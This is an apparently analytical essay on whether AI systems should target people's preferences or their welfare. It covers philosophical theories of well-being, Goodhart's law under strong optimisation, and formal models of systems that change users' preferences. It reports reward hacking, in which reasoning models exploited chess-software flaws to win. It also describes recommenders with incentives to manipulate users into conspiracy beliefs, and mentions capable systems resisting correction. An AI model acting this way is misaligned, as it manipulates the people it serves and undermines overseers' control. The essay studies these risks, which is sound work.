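# Preference and Welfare as Targets for AI: Can the Distinction Be Stated Without Loss Under Optimisation?

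## What is the difference between getting what one wants and faring well?

In philosophy, a person's welfare, or well-being, is how well their life goes for them. A preference is a ranking of one option above another. People usually prefer what is good for them, so economists have long used preferences as a guide to welfare. But people can also prefer what is bad for them. A man who picks up a glass of wine, not knowing that it is poisoned, wants something that will kill him. A woman who gives up the last seat in a lifeboat may want to do so, even though it is bad for her.

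The same gap matters for AI systems. A system that recommends videos or answers questions can aim to give people what they want or to make their lives go better. Its designers can record what people click, choose and say, but have no comparable record of how those people's lives are going. What welfare is partly determines whether designers can write the difference between the two aims into the system's goal and preserve it under strong optimisation.

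Designers can record expressed preference, which is what a person shows by choosing or says when asked. Economists speak of revealed preference when they infer a ranking from a choice, as when a shopper takes the cheaper loaf, and of stated preference when they ask for the ranking, as in a survey. Clicking on a video therefore reveals a preference, and giving it five stars when asked for a rating states one.

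### Theories of welfare

The words "for that person" in the definition of welfare exclude other kinds of goodness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* points out that the serenity of a Vermeer painting is a kind of goodness, but it is not good for the painting. Similarly, a gift to charity may be morally good while it remains an open question whether giving was good for the giver. Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2025) further restricts welfare to what is valuable as an end, not merely as a means. Wealth is valuable only as a means to something else, and a theory of welfare has to identify what that is.

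*What Makes Someone's Life Go Best* (Parfit, 1984) sorts the usual accounts of faring well into three groups. Hedonists hold that the best life for someone is the happiest one. Desire-fulfilment theorists hold that it is the life that best fulfils the person's desires. Objective-list theorists hold that certain things are good or bad for people whether or not they want them. This division is now standard, although *Philosophical Taxonomies of Well Being* proposes a broader one. For choosing between preference and welfare as targets for AI, the important division is between desire-fulfilment theories and the other two. If welfare consists in getting what one wants, a system that gives people what they want, in the right sense of "want", makes their lives go better. But if welfare consists in pleasure, knowledge or friendship, people's wants are at best a guide to it.

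Hedonism in its simplest form goes back to Jeremy Bentham, who measured a pleasure by its duration and intensity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a soul choosing between eighty years of a fulfilling human life and the life of a barely sentient oyster, which has faint pleasures but can last as long as the soul likes. By Bentham's measure, the oyster's life is better if it lasts long enough. Some readers accept this, but many say they would choose the human life however long the oyster lived.

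Another difficulty for hedonism is that quenching a thirst, solving a problem and knowing that one's child is happy do not seem to share any common feeling. Parfit therefore considers a version of hedonism he calls Preference-Hedonism, on which one experience is better than another if the person prefers it while having it. Near the end of his life, Freud refused painkillers because he would rather think in torment than be confusedly euphoric, and on this version thinking in torment was the better state for him. So even a hedonist theory can include preferences, but only those about one's own states of mind. A scientist who falsely believes that she has solved her problem therefore fares just as well as one who has solved it.

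This report uses "preference-satisfaction theory" for the family of desire-fulfilment theories, which hold that a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what he or she prefers. According to Heathwood's *Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, most defenders would add that stronger desires count for more. Parfit argues against counting every desire with the example of a stranger who has what people believe to be a fatal disease. You meet him, feel sympathy and strongly want him to recover. You never meet again, and later, without your knowing, he recovers. If every fulfilled desire makes a life go better, his recovery made your life go better, which Parfit finds implausible.

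Parfit describes a similar stranger, met on a train, in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the book to which the essay is an appendix, and people sometimes confuse the two cases. The woman on the train tells you her life's ambitions, and you want her to succeed, though you know this desire will soon fade. Parfit uses the case to ask whether a desire still counts once it is past. The case shows that a desire need not be conditional on its own persistence, because you want her to succeed whether or not you will still care when she does.

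The natural response to the case of the sick stranger is to count only desires about one's own life, a view Parfit calls the Success Theory. On this view, some facts that a person never learns still affect how well their life goes. If you strongly want not to be deceived and someone deceives you without your noticing, your life goes worse, whereas a hedonist would see no difference.

Restricting desires by subject doesn't settle how to add them up. A summative version adds the strengths of fulfilled desires and subtracts the strengths of unfulfilled ones. Parfit imagines someone who offers to inject you with an addictive drug. Every morning you will wake with a very strong desire for another dose, the supply will never fail, and neither the desire nor the dose will be pleasant or painful. If your wish not to be an addict has a weight of 5, counted once, and each morning's craving has a weight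 of 8, the sum after a year is 8 × 365 − 5 = 2,915, which implies that the injection has greatly benefited you. Parfit rejects this result. He prefers a global version, which counts only preferences about a whole life or a whole stretch of it. In this case, it counts only your preference not to become an addict and your later preference to stop being one.

All of this concerns desires that people have. An idealised preference is what a person would want under better conditions, such as full information and clear reasoning, and it disposes of the poisoned wine at once. The nineteenth-century philosopher Henry Sidgwick described a person's good as what he would now desire if he accurately foresaw the consequences of every course open to him and fully imagined them. He remarked that this standard is ideal yet "does not introduce any judgement of value", because it refers only to facts about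 what someone would want. Sidgwick then gave the account up. Some well-informed desires still looked irrational to him, and he added that the desires must be in harmony with reason, which brings a judgement of value back in. (Whether idealising helps at all is a separate dispute; Fanciullo, in *On Sense and Preference*, suspects that getting what one's perfectly rational self wants might leave one's actual self cold.)

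Parfit takes from John Rawls the case of a man who could do important work in applied mathematics but, knowing all the facts, prefers to spend his life counting blades of grass. On the Success Theory, counting could be the better life for him. An objective-list theorist can deny this, because the list might include knowledge, rational activity and the development of one's abilities as good things, and deception and the loss of liberty as bad ones. But such a theorist has to claim to know which things are good for people, whereas the preference theorist needs only facts about what they want. Both can agree that deception is bad for people, but the Success Theorist thinks it is bad because people do not want it, while the objective-list theorist thinks its badness is the reason they do not want it.

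### Pursuing something and being drawn to it

Heathwood (2019), in *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?*, traces much of the trouble to two senses of the word "desire". He takes an example from the philosopher Justin Gosling. A man badly wants to go for a walk, but he receives a note from a depressed acquaintance who relies on his company and, with a sinking heart, goes to visit instead. Because he went freely, he must have wanted to go in one sense, but in another sense he did not want to at all.

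Heathwood calls the first of these behavioural desire, a disposition to act so as to bring something about. Its strength depends on which things the person would choose over others. Nobody can voluntarily do something without a behavioural desire to do it. With genuine attraction, the person finds the prospect appealing and tends to view it with pleasure, and the strength of the desire is the degree of the appeal. People often do things that don't appeal to them in this way. Heathwood argues that only genuine attraction bears on welfare.

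Heathwood argues that the restriction gives the right answers where simpler theories fail. In one example, you and a friend both crave the last slice of pizza. You say you are full and your friend eats it. Your craving lasts all evening, but you never regret the lie. On a behavioural reading, you acted in your own best interest because you got what you most wanted, whereas on Heathwood's reading you gave something up, as generosity is supposed to involve. He adds that real cases are less clean, since someone who would have felt guilty eating the slice and who enjoys seeing a friend pleased may do better by giving it away.

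Not everyone would draw the line there. In *AI Wellbeing*, a paper on whether AI systems themselves can have welfare, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) report that a purely dispositional account of desire is popular enough that one of its opponents calls it the standard theory. They also find it conceivable that someone could be motivated by moral desires without any pleasure. Heathwood can grant that such states exist and are desires in the behavioural sense, but he denies that satisfying them is by itself a benefit. His denial rests on judgements about cases like the pizza.

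This is awkward for anyone who works from records of behaviour. Choices reveal behavioural desire by definition, and economists favour that sense of desire partly because it makes welfare measurable. But as Heathwood says, measurability is no indication that the resulting theory of welfare is true. Fanciullo goes further, holding that choice is too weakly linked to genuine preference even to serve as evidence of it, since people go to the dentist and to early meetings every day without genuinely preferring to. Asking people helps only somewhat, since they are often wrong about their own feelings. Fanciullo's verdict on choice seems too sweeping, and he softens it himself when he discusses the conditions under which choices might be informative.

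### Preference as evidence

Those conditions come from treating preferences as evidence of welfare rather than as what welfare consists of, as Hausman and McPherson (2009) propose in *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare Economics*. They deny that welfare is the satisfaction of preferences because people's preferences are not always self-interested, and because false beliefs can lead even self-interested people to prefer what is worse for them. They argue that economists can still use preferences because, in the right circumstances, preferences reliably indicate what is good for people, whatever welfare turns out to be.

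Hausman later spelled out these circumstances, which Fanciullo summarises as three conditions. People must have adequate information about their options, exercise good judgement over them, and choose on the basis of their own interest. The man with the poisoned wine fails the first condition because he lacks information. Someone who gives in to a temptation against her better judgement fails the second. The friend who gave up the pizza meets both of those conditions but was not choosing on the basis of his own interest, so his choice is weak evidence of what was good for him. Hausman (2012) concludes in *Why Satisfy Preferences?* that there is little reason to satisfy preferences when they are not good evidence of benefit.

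Some philosophers still hold that preference satisfaction constitutes welfare, and *A defence of informed preference satisfaction theories of welfare* defends a version of that view. The disagreement matters in practice. If satisfying the right preferences constitutes welfare, then a system that identifies and satisfies them has secured the person's welfare. If preferences are only evidence of welfare, a system could satisfy every one of them and still leave the person badly off.

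*Hausman and McPherson on Welfare Economics and Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare* (2015) objects that the evidential view still requires showing that self-interested preferences are reliable enough evidence of welfare, or at least the best available. One cannot show that without some independent idea of how people are doing. Fanciullo reports that Hausman answers by relying on platitudes, such as that good friends and adequate nutrition usually make a life better. These platitudes are modest and hard to dispute, but they are still claims about what is good for people, so the evidential view needs some such claims, though very few.

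### What it would mean to state the distinction without loss

A handful of technical words connect these theories to machines. Optimisation is searching among possible actions for those that score highest on a given target, and the target is whatever quantity the search tries to raise. A proxy is a measurable quantity that stands in for the goal one cares about, as minutes watched might stand in for enjoyment. A policy is a rule that fixes what a system does in each situation it may meet. Reward is the number that a system receives for what it does during training, and training adjusts the policy so that the total reward goes up. To train a chatbot on ratings, developers typically have people score or compare its replies, fit a second model to predict those judgements, and adjust the chatbot so that its replies earn higher predicted scores. (Tan Zhi-Xuan and co-authors have criticised the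 wider practice of aligning AI systems with preferences.)

This report uses its own reading of the title question. The distinction between preference and welfare can be stated at three levels: as a theory of what makes a life go well, as a formal objective that scores every outcome, or as a measurement that an observer can record about actual people. A statement at a given level is lossless if it ranks every outcome the system can reach in the same order as the original theory does, with no further value judgement added.

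Gosling's afternoon shows how the levels can disagree. Suppose that the walk appealed to the man far more than anything about the visit did. On Heathwood's theory, the walk was then better for him. A formal objective that scores outcomes by their appeal to him also ranks the walk higher, so nothing is lost at that level. But the record of his choice ranks the visit higher, so a system that learns from that record will not learn the theory's ranking.

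Writing a theory down as scores can cause loss even before anyone measures anything. For a score u to represent a person's preferences, u(A) must be at least as high as u(B) exactly when the person likes A at least as well as B. Such a score exists only if the preferences are complete, meaning that the person can compare any two options, and transitive, meaning that if the person likes A at least as well as B and B at least as well as C, they also like A at least as well as C. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* gives examples where each condition fails. Someone may be unable to say whether the destruction of the pyramids at Giza would be worse than the extinction of the giant panda, but any pair of scores ranks one as worse or both as equally bad. A stamp collector may prefer stamp A to B, B to C and C to A, and no three numbers can represent this cycle. In both cases,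 whoever writes the objective has to supply a ranking that the person did not.

The ban on added value judgements comes from Sidgwick's remark about his ideal standard. Objective-list theories as such do not violate it, since their value judgements are part of the theory from the start. A designer who had to decide how much friendship is worth a given amount of knowledge, because the list did not specify this, would violate it. So would anyone who began with informed preferences and then, like Sidgwick, removed the unreasonable ones.

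Only the outcomes a system can reach matter, so the same statement can be lossless for one system and not for another. A bookseller's record of a customer's purchases might rank forty novels in exactly the order that suits her, but this doesn't show how well it would rank novels that a machine could write to make her buy them.

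## What does strong optimisation do when preferences stay fixed?

The bookseller's record could fail on machine-written novels even if the customer's tastes never changed. To show how, this section assumes that everyone's preferences stay fixed. If M is the signal that a system optimises, such as a predicted rating, and G is the person's welfare, then M = G + error, where the error is the part of M that does not reflect welfare.

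Suppose that welfare and error are independent across the available options and that each follows a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1). Because they vary equally, each accounts for half of any score on average, so an option that scores M = 4 has an expected welfare of 2, and one that scores 8 has an expected welfare of 4. The score overstates welfare by an average of 2 in the first case and 4 in the second, so the gap grows as selection tightens, but the person can still expect to do better with the higher-scoring option.

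The error may instead have a heavy tail, which means that extreme errors are rare but far more common than under a bell curve. In that case, as the system picks options with higher and higher scores, expected welfare rises for a while and then falls back towards 0, the average for options picked at random.

The result of strong optimisation depends on the tail of the error distribution, because a high score can come from high welfare, a large error or some of each. If welfare and error each follow a standard bell curve, a score of 4 made up of welfare 2 and error 2 is about 55 times as common as one made up of welfare 0 and error 4, since one very large deviation is much rarer than two moderate ones. Suppose instead that large errors follow a power law, with frequency inversely proportional to size raised to the power 3.5. To score 100, an option with welfare 4 needs an error of 96, which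 is only about 15 per cent more common than an error of 100. But welfare of 4 is about 3,000 times rarer than welfare of 0, so nearly all the options that score 100 have ordinary welfare and an enormous error. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* turns this into a rule for independent errors. It advises against optimising too hard if the error is heavy-tailed, but says that if it is light-tailed "you can go full speed ahead".

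### How a proxy fails

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is usually quoted as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes four mechanisms behind it, following an earlier paper by Manheim and Garrabrant.

Regressional Goodhart requires only that the proxy be imperfectly correlated with the target. A coach who picks a basketball team by height will get better players than a coach who picks at random, but not players as good as their height suggests. The example with two bell curves is of this kind, because selection gives a smaller gain than the proxy predicts but does no harm.

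In causal Goodhart, the proxy is correlated with the goal but does not cause it, so raising the proxy does not raise the goal, just as carrying an umbrella does not bring rain. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of a chatbot whose informative answers tend to be long. A model that predicts ratings may then score length itself, and a system trained on those scores will write longer answers that are no better. A system fitted to people's choices can make a related mistake. If someone chooses a well-paid job for what the money will buy, the system may treat the pay as an end. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) proves that, in a simple constructed example, even slightly mixing means and ends leads to severe misalignment once a policy maximises the learned reward.

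Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimisation goes beyond the range in which the correlation between proxy and target was observed. A reader who has always preferred thrillers with more twists may still hate one with a twist on every page. Weak optimisation doesn't reveal this problem because it never produces such a book.

In adversarial Goodhart, something actively exploits the proxy. A seller who knows that a recommender counts clicks can write titles that misdescribe the contents, and customers will click without any change in their tastes. Demski and Garrabrant add that a search over a rich enough space can find such strategies without an outside manipulator. They expect the mechanisms to appear as optimisation increases, roughly in the order regressional, causal, extremal, adversarial, so success against one is poor evidence about the next. The 2022 experiments on predicted ratings used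 models too weak to show the adversarial kind, and *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* cautions against extrapolating from them. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) cites tests of later, stronger systems. Reasoning models told to beat a chess engine often exploited flaws in the game's software once they inferred that they could not win legally.

### When selection helps and when it harms

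El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, formalise the law. They keep only the top-scoring fraction of options, shrink that fraction towards zero, and track the correlation between M and G among the remaining options. They call the law weak if the correlation vanishes and strong if it turns negative, so that further selection does harm. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption that the error is independent of the goal and add a benign case, in which the correlation vanishes but the expected goal still rises to its maximum.

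The labels shifted between the two papers, because the formal definitions of 2025 go by where the goal ends up. The law is weak if the expected goal stays short of its maximum and strong if it sinks to its minimum. With G read as welfare, the main cases are these:

| Welfare | Error | Expected welfare as selection tightens | 2024 label | 2025 label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal, independent | Rises without limit | Weak | Benign |
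| Uniform from 0 to 1 | Exponential, independent | Rises, then levels off | Weak | Weak |
| Uniform from 0 to 1 | Power law, independent | Rises, then falls back to the average | Strong | Weak |
| Exponential | Power law, larger where welfare is low | Falls to its minimum | Not studied | Strong |
| Unlimited on the bad side only | Tail heaviest where welfare is worst | Falls without limit | Infinite | Strong |

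An independent error can make the correlation negative because a power-law error that exceeds a high threshold tends to exceed it by a wide margin, and the margin grows with the threshold. With a power of 3.5, the average margin is two-thirds of the threshold. To score at least 10, an option with welfare 1 needs an error of at least 9, and options with errors that large score 16 on average. An option with welfare 0 needs an error of at least 10, and those options average about 16.7. Among options that score at least 10, those with lower welfare therefore tend to have higher scores.

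This can happen even with a proxy that looks excellent. El-Mhamdi and Hoang estimate that when the error has a thick tail and the overall correlation is 0.9, selecting fewer than the top 49 per cent can be counterproductive. Selecting only the top 1 per cent safely would require a correlation of about 0.99995.

Strong optimisation does far less harm when welfare and error are normally distributed, even if they are not independent. Let a be the variance of welfare, b the variance of the error and c their covariance, which is positive when the two tend to rise together. Expected welfare at a high score is then close to (a + c)/(a + b + 2c) times that score. The multiplier is a half when a = b and c = 0. Majka and El-Mhamdi prove their result when a is larger than b, which guarantees that a + c is positive. Since a + c is also the covariance of M with G, a designer who sees that the proxy rises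 with welfare in ordinary cases can infer that it will keep doing so at the extremes, if everything is normally distributed.

That inference fails in their other example, where welfare is never negative and options with low welfare are most likely to have large errors. Misleading headlines fit this pattern because they draw many clicks but give the reader little. As the minimum score m rises, expected welfare falls in proportion to 1/m^(b−1), where b is now the power that governs the error's tail. A larger b means a lighter tail but makes welfare fall faster. Doubling m cuts expected welfare to a quarter if b is 3 and to a sixteenth if b is 5. Heavier tails are therefore worse when errors are independent, but not in general.

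### Leaving out something people value

A designer can also create a gap by leaving something out of the objective. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) describe a recommender whose designer cares about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and because attention is limited, the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement and diversity are hard to measure, and well-being is extremely hard to measure. The designer includes only revenue and engagement in the objective.

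Suppose the recommender starts with 1 unit each of revenue and engagement and 7 units each of diversity and well-being, which uses the whole budget and gives a utility of 16. As it shifts resources to revenue and engagement, the two attributes in its objective, utility rises until all four attributes are at 5 units, for a total of 20. The recommender can still increase its objective, so it continues. If no attribute can go below zero, it stops with about 7.1 units each of revenue and engagement and no diversity or well-being. Utility is then about 14.1, lower than at the start.

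The general theorem covers any objective that omits at least one attribute and rises continuously with each attribute it includes. It assumes that utility and the use of resources also rise continuously with every attribute, and that the system eventually pushes the objective as high as it can go. It also assumes that, for every level of utility, the set of feasible states at or above that level is compact, which means roughly that changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad. Under these assumptions, for any level of utility, however low, optimisation will end at or below that level if an omitted attribute can fall far enough. Compactness is also necessary, because without it a system can fully optimise some incomplete objective without driving utility down in this way.

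The theorem's conclusion depends heavily on the assumption about how far an omitted attribute can fall. In the recommender example, a floor at zero limits the damage to about 2 units. The theorem implies disaster only where an omitted attribute, such as health or freedom, can become very bad and the system has the power to make it so.

### Is welfare a separate quantity?

A preference theorist can let G in the equation M = G + error stand for preference satisfaction, even though the equation seems to treat welfare and preference as different things. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's definition of utility supports this reading, since they define it as the human's preference over states of the world. El-Mhamdi and Hoang also suggest that G might be an adequate aggregation of human preferences. The error is then the difference between what people click or say and what they actually prefer, and none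 of these theorems shows that satisfying people's preferences can fail to benefit them.

The reply is correct as a defence of the theory, but it doesn't help with a system trained on clicks, because the mathematics is the same whichever quantity G is. It also assumes that people's preferences supply a definite G, and the stamp collector's circular preferences do not. Maier and colleagues hold that even a single person rarely has a coherent utility function. This is a difficulty for their own argument too, which assumes there is a true goal that the proxy fails to match.

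Scott Alexander's *The Tails Coming Apart As Metaphor For Life* (2018) raises a broader doubt about whether G is definite at the extremes. In surveys of happiness, Scandinavian countries rank highest when people rate their lives from 0 to 10, Latin American countries lead on positive emotion, and African countries lead on how meaningful people find their lives. Everyone agrees that a healthy millionaire with a loving family is happier than a prisoner in chronic pain, so the word "happy" refers to something. But people learn the word from cases like these, in which all the measures give the same ranking, and such cases do not settle which measure counts when a Finn scores higher on one and a Costa Rican on another.

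Alexander thinks that moral theories diverge in the same way, but more severely. They all imply that stealing from the poor is bad and giving to charity is good, but taken to the limit, one leads to a universe filled with drugged rats and another to endless songs of praise. He concedes that his title understates the problem. The person with the strongest grip still has strong arms, whereas a universe of blissful nervous tissue would be an abomination by religious standards, not merely second best. He prefers to compare moral theories to train lines that share a track through the city centre and then run to opposite ends of the map.

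Theories of welfare disagree in this way about Parfit's addictive drug, which is a great benefit if satisfied cravings add up and no benefit if only pleasure counts. The disagreement would matter in practice if a system made such cravings easy to create. Alexander says that the problem arises only for people who, like him, think morality depends on our conception of it, and that others should do what is actually ethical. But the others seem to face a problem too, because even if there is a fact about which theory is right, and G is therefore definite everywhere, the ordinary cases on which the theories agree give a designer no evidence about which theory to build in.

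### The case for a limit

Maier and colleagues conclude that developers should limit how strongly they optimise general-purpose AI systems. They argue that nobody can write the true goal down mathematically, so nobody can know how the proxy's error is distributed. Because the error can grow along any of the many dimensions the proxy leaves unconstrained, a thin tail is unlikely and the strong form of Goodhart's law is "a plausible default". They recommend that developers stop training early or restrict what a model can represent, because nobody can find the breaking point in advance and a capable system might resist later correction.

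The evidence for that default is limited. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) study chatbots trained on predicted ratings, with a penalty for straying from the starting model. If the error in the predicted ratings is light-tailed, loosening the penalty allows arbitrarily high utility. If it is heavy-tailed, some policies earn arbitrarily high reward but are no more useful than the starting model. Their measurements of actual reward models were consistent with light-tailed error, though they warn that future sources of reward may differ.

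Those measurements do not settle the matter either. El-Mhamdi and Hoang point out, in what they call a somewhat speculative passage, that the error can have a long tail even when the score does not. An option that would be disastrous for people but gets an ordinary score has a huge error by definition. A long tail of such options would therefore give the error a long tail too, which the distribution of scores would not show.

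Still, if the tail of the error can't be observed, there is no direct evidence that it is heavy. Maier and colleagues acknowledge that the theorems cover only particular families of distributions, and that in benign cases a limit on optimisation gives up real gains. Their argument is more convincing as a case for precaution than as a prediction. It is strongest for systems that can reach many unfamiliar outcomes and do irreversible harm, and weak for a system that ranks forty existing novels.

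A developer who wants the insurance still has to decide how much optimisation to allow. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves that, however little information about the true reward the system receives, there is some proxy with which a sufficiently constrained agent improves on the present. It also shows that a sufficiently capable agent pursuing an expected proxy reward causes catastrophe unless an astronomical amount of information went into the proxy. A useful level of optimisation therefore exists in that model, but the developer would still have to find it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell would instead have people revise the objective as the world changes. They can guarantee improvement near the current state if the system wastes nothing, the objective covers whatever people currently care about most at the margin, and the system moves slowly enough for people to react.

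Quantilisation, which Demski and Garrabrant discuss, limits optimisation by having the system draw at random from the best fraction f of a trusted set of actions. If the average error across the whole set is at most c, the expected overestimate is at most c/f. If c is 0.02 points, this bound is 2 points when the system chooses from the top 1 per cent and 200 points when it chooses from the top 0.01 per cent. But someone has to supply the trusted set and estimate c. Demski and Garrabrant also warn that as someone lowers f, performance will seem to improve while the risk rises, until the system fails, possibly suddenly.

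## What happens when the system can change the preferences it is meant to satisfy?

Suppose a system could score exactly how far each person gets what they prefer. As long as preferences stay fixed, the system can raise this score only by giving people more of what they want. If it can also change preferences, it can raise the score by making people want things that are easier to get.

Parfit's addictive drug, in *Reasons and Persons*, is a case of this kind. Whoever gives you the injection makes you crave the drug every morning and then supplies it. On the summative theory this is an improvement, because a satisfied desire adds the same amount to the sum however it arose and however long you have had it. A drug that caused stronger cravings would count as an even greater improvement. If each craving had a weight of 80 instead of 8, the total for the year would rise from 2,915 to 29,195,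 although the dose would be no more pleasant.

Parfit's global version avoids this result because your preferences about your life as a whole are against the drug both before and after the injection. But someone who can create a craving may also be able to change a preference about a whole life. A second drug, for example, might make addicts glad to be addicts. After both injections, you would crave the dose every morning and, considering your life as a whole, would not want to live any other way.

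In *Two Ways to Satisfy (and No Way to Satisfy Utilitarians)*, Zinke answers the objection that changing a person's preference may frustrate another preference they have about it. Her general method is to start with the highest-order preference and work down, so that no step frustrates a preference the person still has. For example, Ann, a teenager, wants to be a pop star and also wants nobody to change that ambition. Changing the ambition first would frustrate her other wish, so Zinke says one should change that wish first and the ambition afterwards. Zinke allows for one exception, a preference that nobody interfere with that preference itself, but adds that enough satisfaction elsewhere could outweigh the loss from frustrating it.

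The weak point in this reply is the word "still". Parfit's example of the stranger on the train showed that a desire need not be conditional on your continuing to have it. Your wish not to become an addict is probably like this: you wanted to avoid addiction whether or not you would later mind it. If past preferences count, the two injections frustrate this one, whatever order you received them in.

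Even so, the later preference counts too, since it may last for decades and whoever designs the second drug can make it as strong as they like. The global theorist can condemn the injections only by holding that the earlier preference about your life outranks the later one. That cannot be a general rule. A woman may prefer a childless life at twenty but at forty prefer the life she has with her children, and few people would say that her preference at twenty should determine how well her life has gone. The global reply therefore answers the case of Parfit's original drug, which does not change your view of your life as a whole, but not the case of a system that can change that view.

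### Good and bad ways to change a preference

Zinke is writing about preference utilitarianism, the view that people should do whatever produces the most preference satisfaction overall. You can satisfy a preference by changing the facts to fit it, or you can change the preference to fit the facts. If Ann would rather have an apple than the banana she is holding, you can give her an apple or make her prefer the banana. If Ben is starving, you can feed him or make him want to die. If only the amount of satisfaction matters, changing the preference is not wrong in itself.

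Zinke thinks it is sometimes right to change a person's preference. In one example, Ann wants to sing pop music, but her voice is terrible and lessons won't help. Her parents seem to do her a favour if they interest her in painting or sport until she forgets about pop music. Years later, Ann wants to honeymoon in the mountains while her husband wants the sea. They can afford only one trip and refuse to travel separately, so the only way to satisfy both is to change what one of them wants.

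Zinke's counterexample is a preference adjustment machine. It deletes every preference that the facts do not satisfy and creates the strongest possible preference for whatever is the case. If the last dinosaur died on a Tuesday, anyone plugged into the machine fervently wants it to have died on a Tuesday. The machine gives people as much preference satisfaction as they can have, so a preference utilitarian should want everyone to be plugged in. Zinke finds this conclusion counterintuitive, and she reports that the intuition is no weaker if the machine can only redirect existing preferences, not create new ones.

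She then tries out a rule, the Preference Principle, under which people should satisfy actual preferences first and change them only where satisfying them is impossible. This permits the painting lessons and rules out Parfit's injection, since you could have gone on not being an addict. She doubts the rule's justification, because if satisfaction is all that matters, there is no reason to favour the preferences someone has now over those they could have. The reasons that come to mind are about autonomy or being the author of one's own preferences, and the theory has no natural place for them.

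Zinke examines only this principle in detail, and she fears but does not prove that most variants would fare no better. A preference theorist about welfare can also reply, as a preference utilitarian cannot, that people in the machine fare extremely well but that putting them there is wrong because it violates their autonomy. This reply is consistent, but it makes welfare an unsafe target by itself, because a system that maximised welfare in this sense would build the machine unless its designers added a separate rule against it. Anyone who thinks the people in the machine are badly off needs a different theory of welfare.

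### A model in which evaluations change

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) formalise the problem in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. They start from the Markov decision process, the standard model of a system that acts step by step. At each step the world is in a state s, the system takes an action a, the world moves to a new state s′, and a fixed function R(s, a, s′) gives the reward. In their dynamic-reward model, or DR-MDP, the reward function can change along with the person.

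The model has five parts, ⟨S, Θ, A, T, R_θ⟩. S is the set of world states and A is the set of actions. Θ is the set of the person's possible evaluative states. An evaluative state θ includes anything that affects how the person judges what happens, such as preferences, beliefs and moods. Each θ has a reward function R_θ(s, a, s′). T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) is the probability that the world moves to s′ and the person to θ′ when the system takes action a. Since θ′ can depend on a, the system can affect how the person will judge its later actions.

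Each reward function scores every possible step, including steps at which the person would be in some other evaluative state. For example, a sober woman can have a firm view about what her friends should do if she gets drunk and asks for her car keys. A policy is optimal with respect to θ if it has the highest expected total of R_θ over the horizon of H steps that the system takes into account. Carroll and colleagues call a situation normatively ambiguous if no single policy is optimal with respect to every evaluative state that the person could reach.

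In the paper's main example, a system can either show a man called Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. If it shows them, Bob becomes or remains a conspiracy theorist, and if it does nothing, he returns to his natural state. In that state, he wants the system never to show him conspiracy theories, even if he were to become a conspiracy theorist. As a conspiracy theorist, he wants the system always to show them, even if he were to stop being one. No policy is best by both standards, so the situation is normatively ambiguous.

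To say that the system influenced Bob, one needs a baseline. Carroll and colleagues use the inaction policy, π_noop, under which the system always does nothing. A policy π influences the person if the sequence of evaluative states has a different probability distribution under π than under inaction:

P(θ₀, …, θ_{H−1} | π) ≠ P(θ₀, …, θ_{H−1} | π_noop)

An objective creates an influence incentive if every optimal policy influences the person in this sense. The definition is deliberately broad, covering welcome changes and changes that are only side effects of pursuing something else. For example, a tutoring system has an influence incentive if every optimal policy makes the pupil like algebra more. The baseline is not always obvious. For a news recommender, Carroll and colleagues treat serving ordinary news as doing nothing, and they acknowledge that this choice is somewhat arbitrary.

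### The conspiracy example under real-time reward

Before one can say what the system should do, one has to decide which evaluative state judges each step. Under real-time reward, the person judges each step as they are at that step, and the system maximises the expected value of

R_θ₀(s₀, a₀, s₁) + R_θ₁(s₁, a₁, s₂) + … + R_θ_{H−1}(s_{H−1}, a_{H−1}, s_H)

Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained to maximise clicks over time implicitly pursue real-time reward, because each click comes from the user as they are at that moment. Real-time reward is close to Parfit's summative theory, which counts each morning's craving at the strength it has that morning. Carroll and colleagues also compare seven other objectives, including one that judges every step by the person's initial evaluations.

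Bob begins in his natural state and gives the first act of influence −100. By the next step he is a conspiracy theorist, and he gives each further act +100. Suppose that natural Bob gives 10 to each step of inaction, the value in a mathematically identical example in the same paper. The totals are then:

| Steps | Always influence | Always do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −100 | 10 |
| 2 | 0 | 20 |
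| 3 | 100 | 30 |
| 10 | 800 | 100 |

A system that plans three or more steps ahead will therefore turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist, even though he objects at the start. If inaction scored 0 instead, influencing Bob and leaving him alone would tie at two steps. The system would then have no influence incentive at that horizon, because leaving him alone would be one of the optimal policies. Influence would still score higher from three steps onwards.

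Carroll and colleagues' Theorem 1 generalises this to a class of models with finitely many states and actions. The person has exactly two evaluative states, an initial one, θ_N, and an influenced one, θ_I. Nothing happens by chance. The person moves to θ_I only if the system takes a particular action in a particular state that it is able to reach, and can never move back. Let r̄(π, s, θ) be the average real-time reward per step in the long run if the system follows π from state s and evaluative state θ. Write s₀ for the initial state, s_I for the state just after the influence, and Π_N for the set of policies that never influence the person. The theorem's condition is that, for some policy π and some positive number ε,

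r̄(π, s_I, θ_I) − max r̄(π′, s₀, θ_N) > ε

where the maximum is over all π′ in Π_N. In words, the influenced person can give a higher average reward in the long run than the uninfluenced person ever would. If so, real-time reward creates an influence incentive at every sufficiently long horizon.

The proof works because reaching the influenced state takes a fixed number of steps and lowers the score by a fixed amount, while the total advantage afterwards grows with every step. In Bob's case, the first step of influence scores 110 less than inaction and each later step scores 90 more, so over H steps influence has the higher total once 90 × (H − 1) exceeds 110. Strictly, the theorem does not cover Bob, because he recovers when the system does nothing, but it would if the change were permanent.

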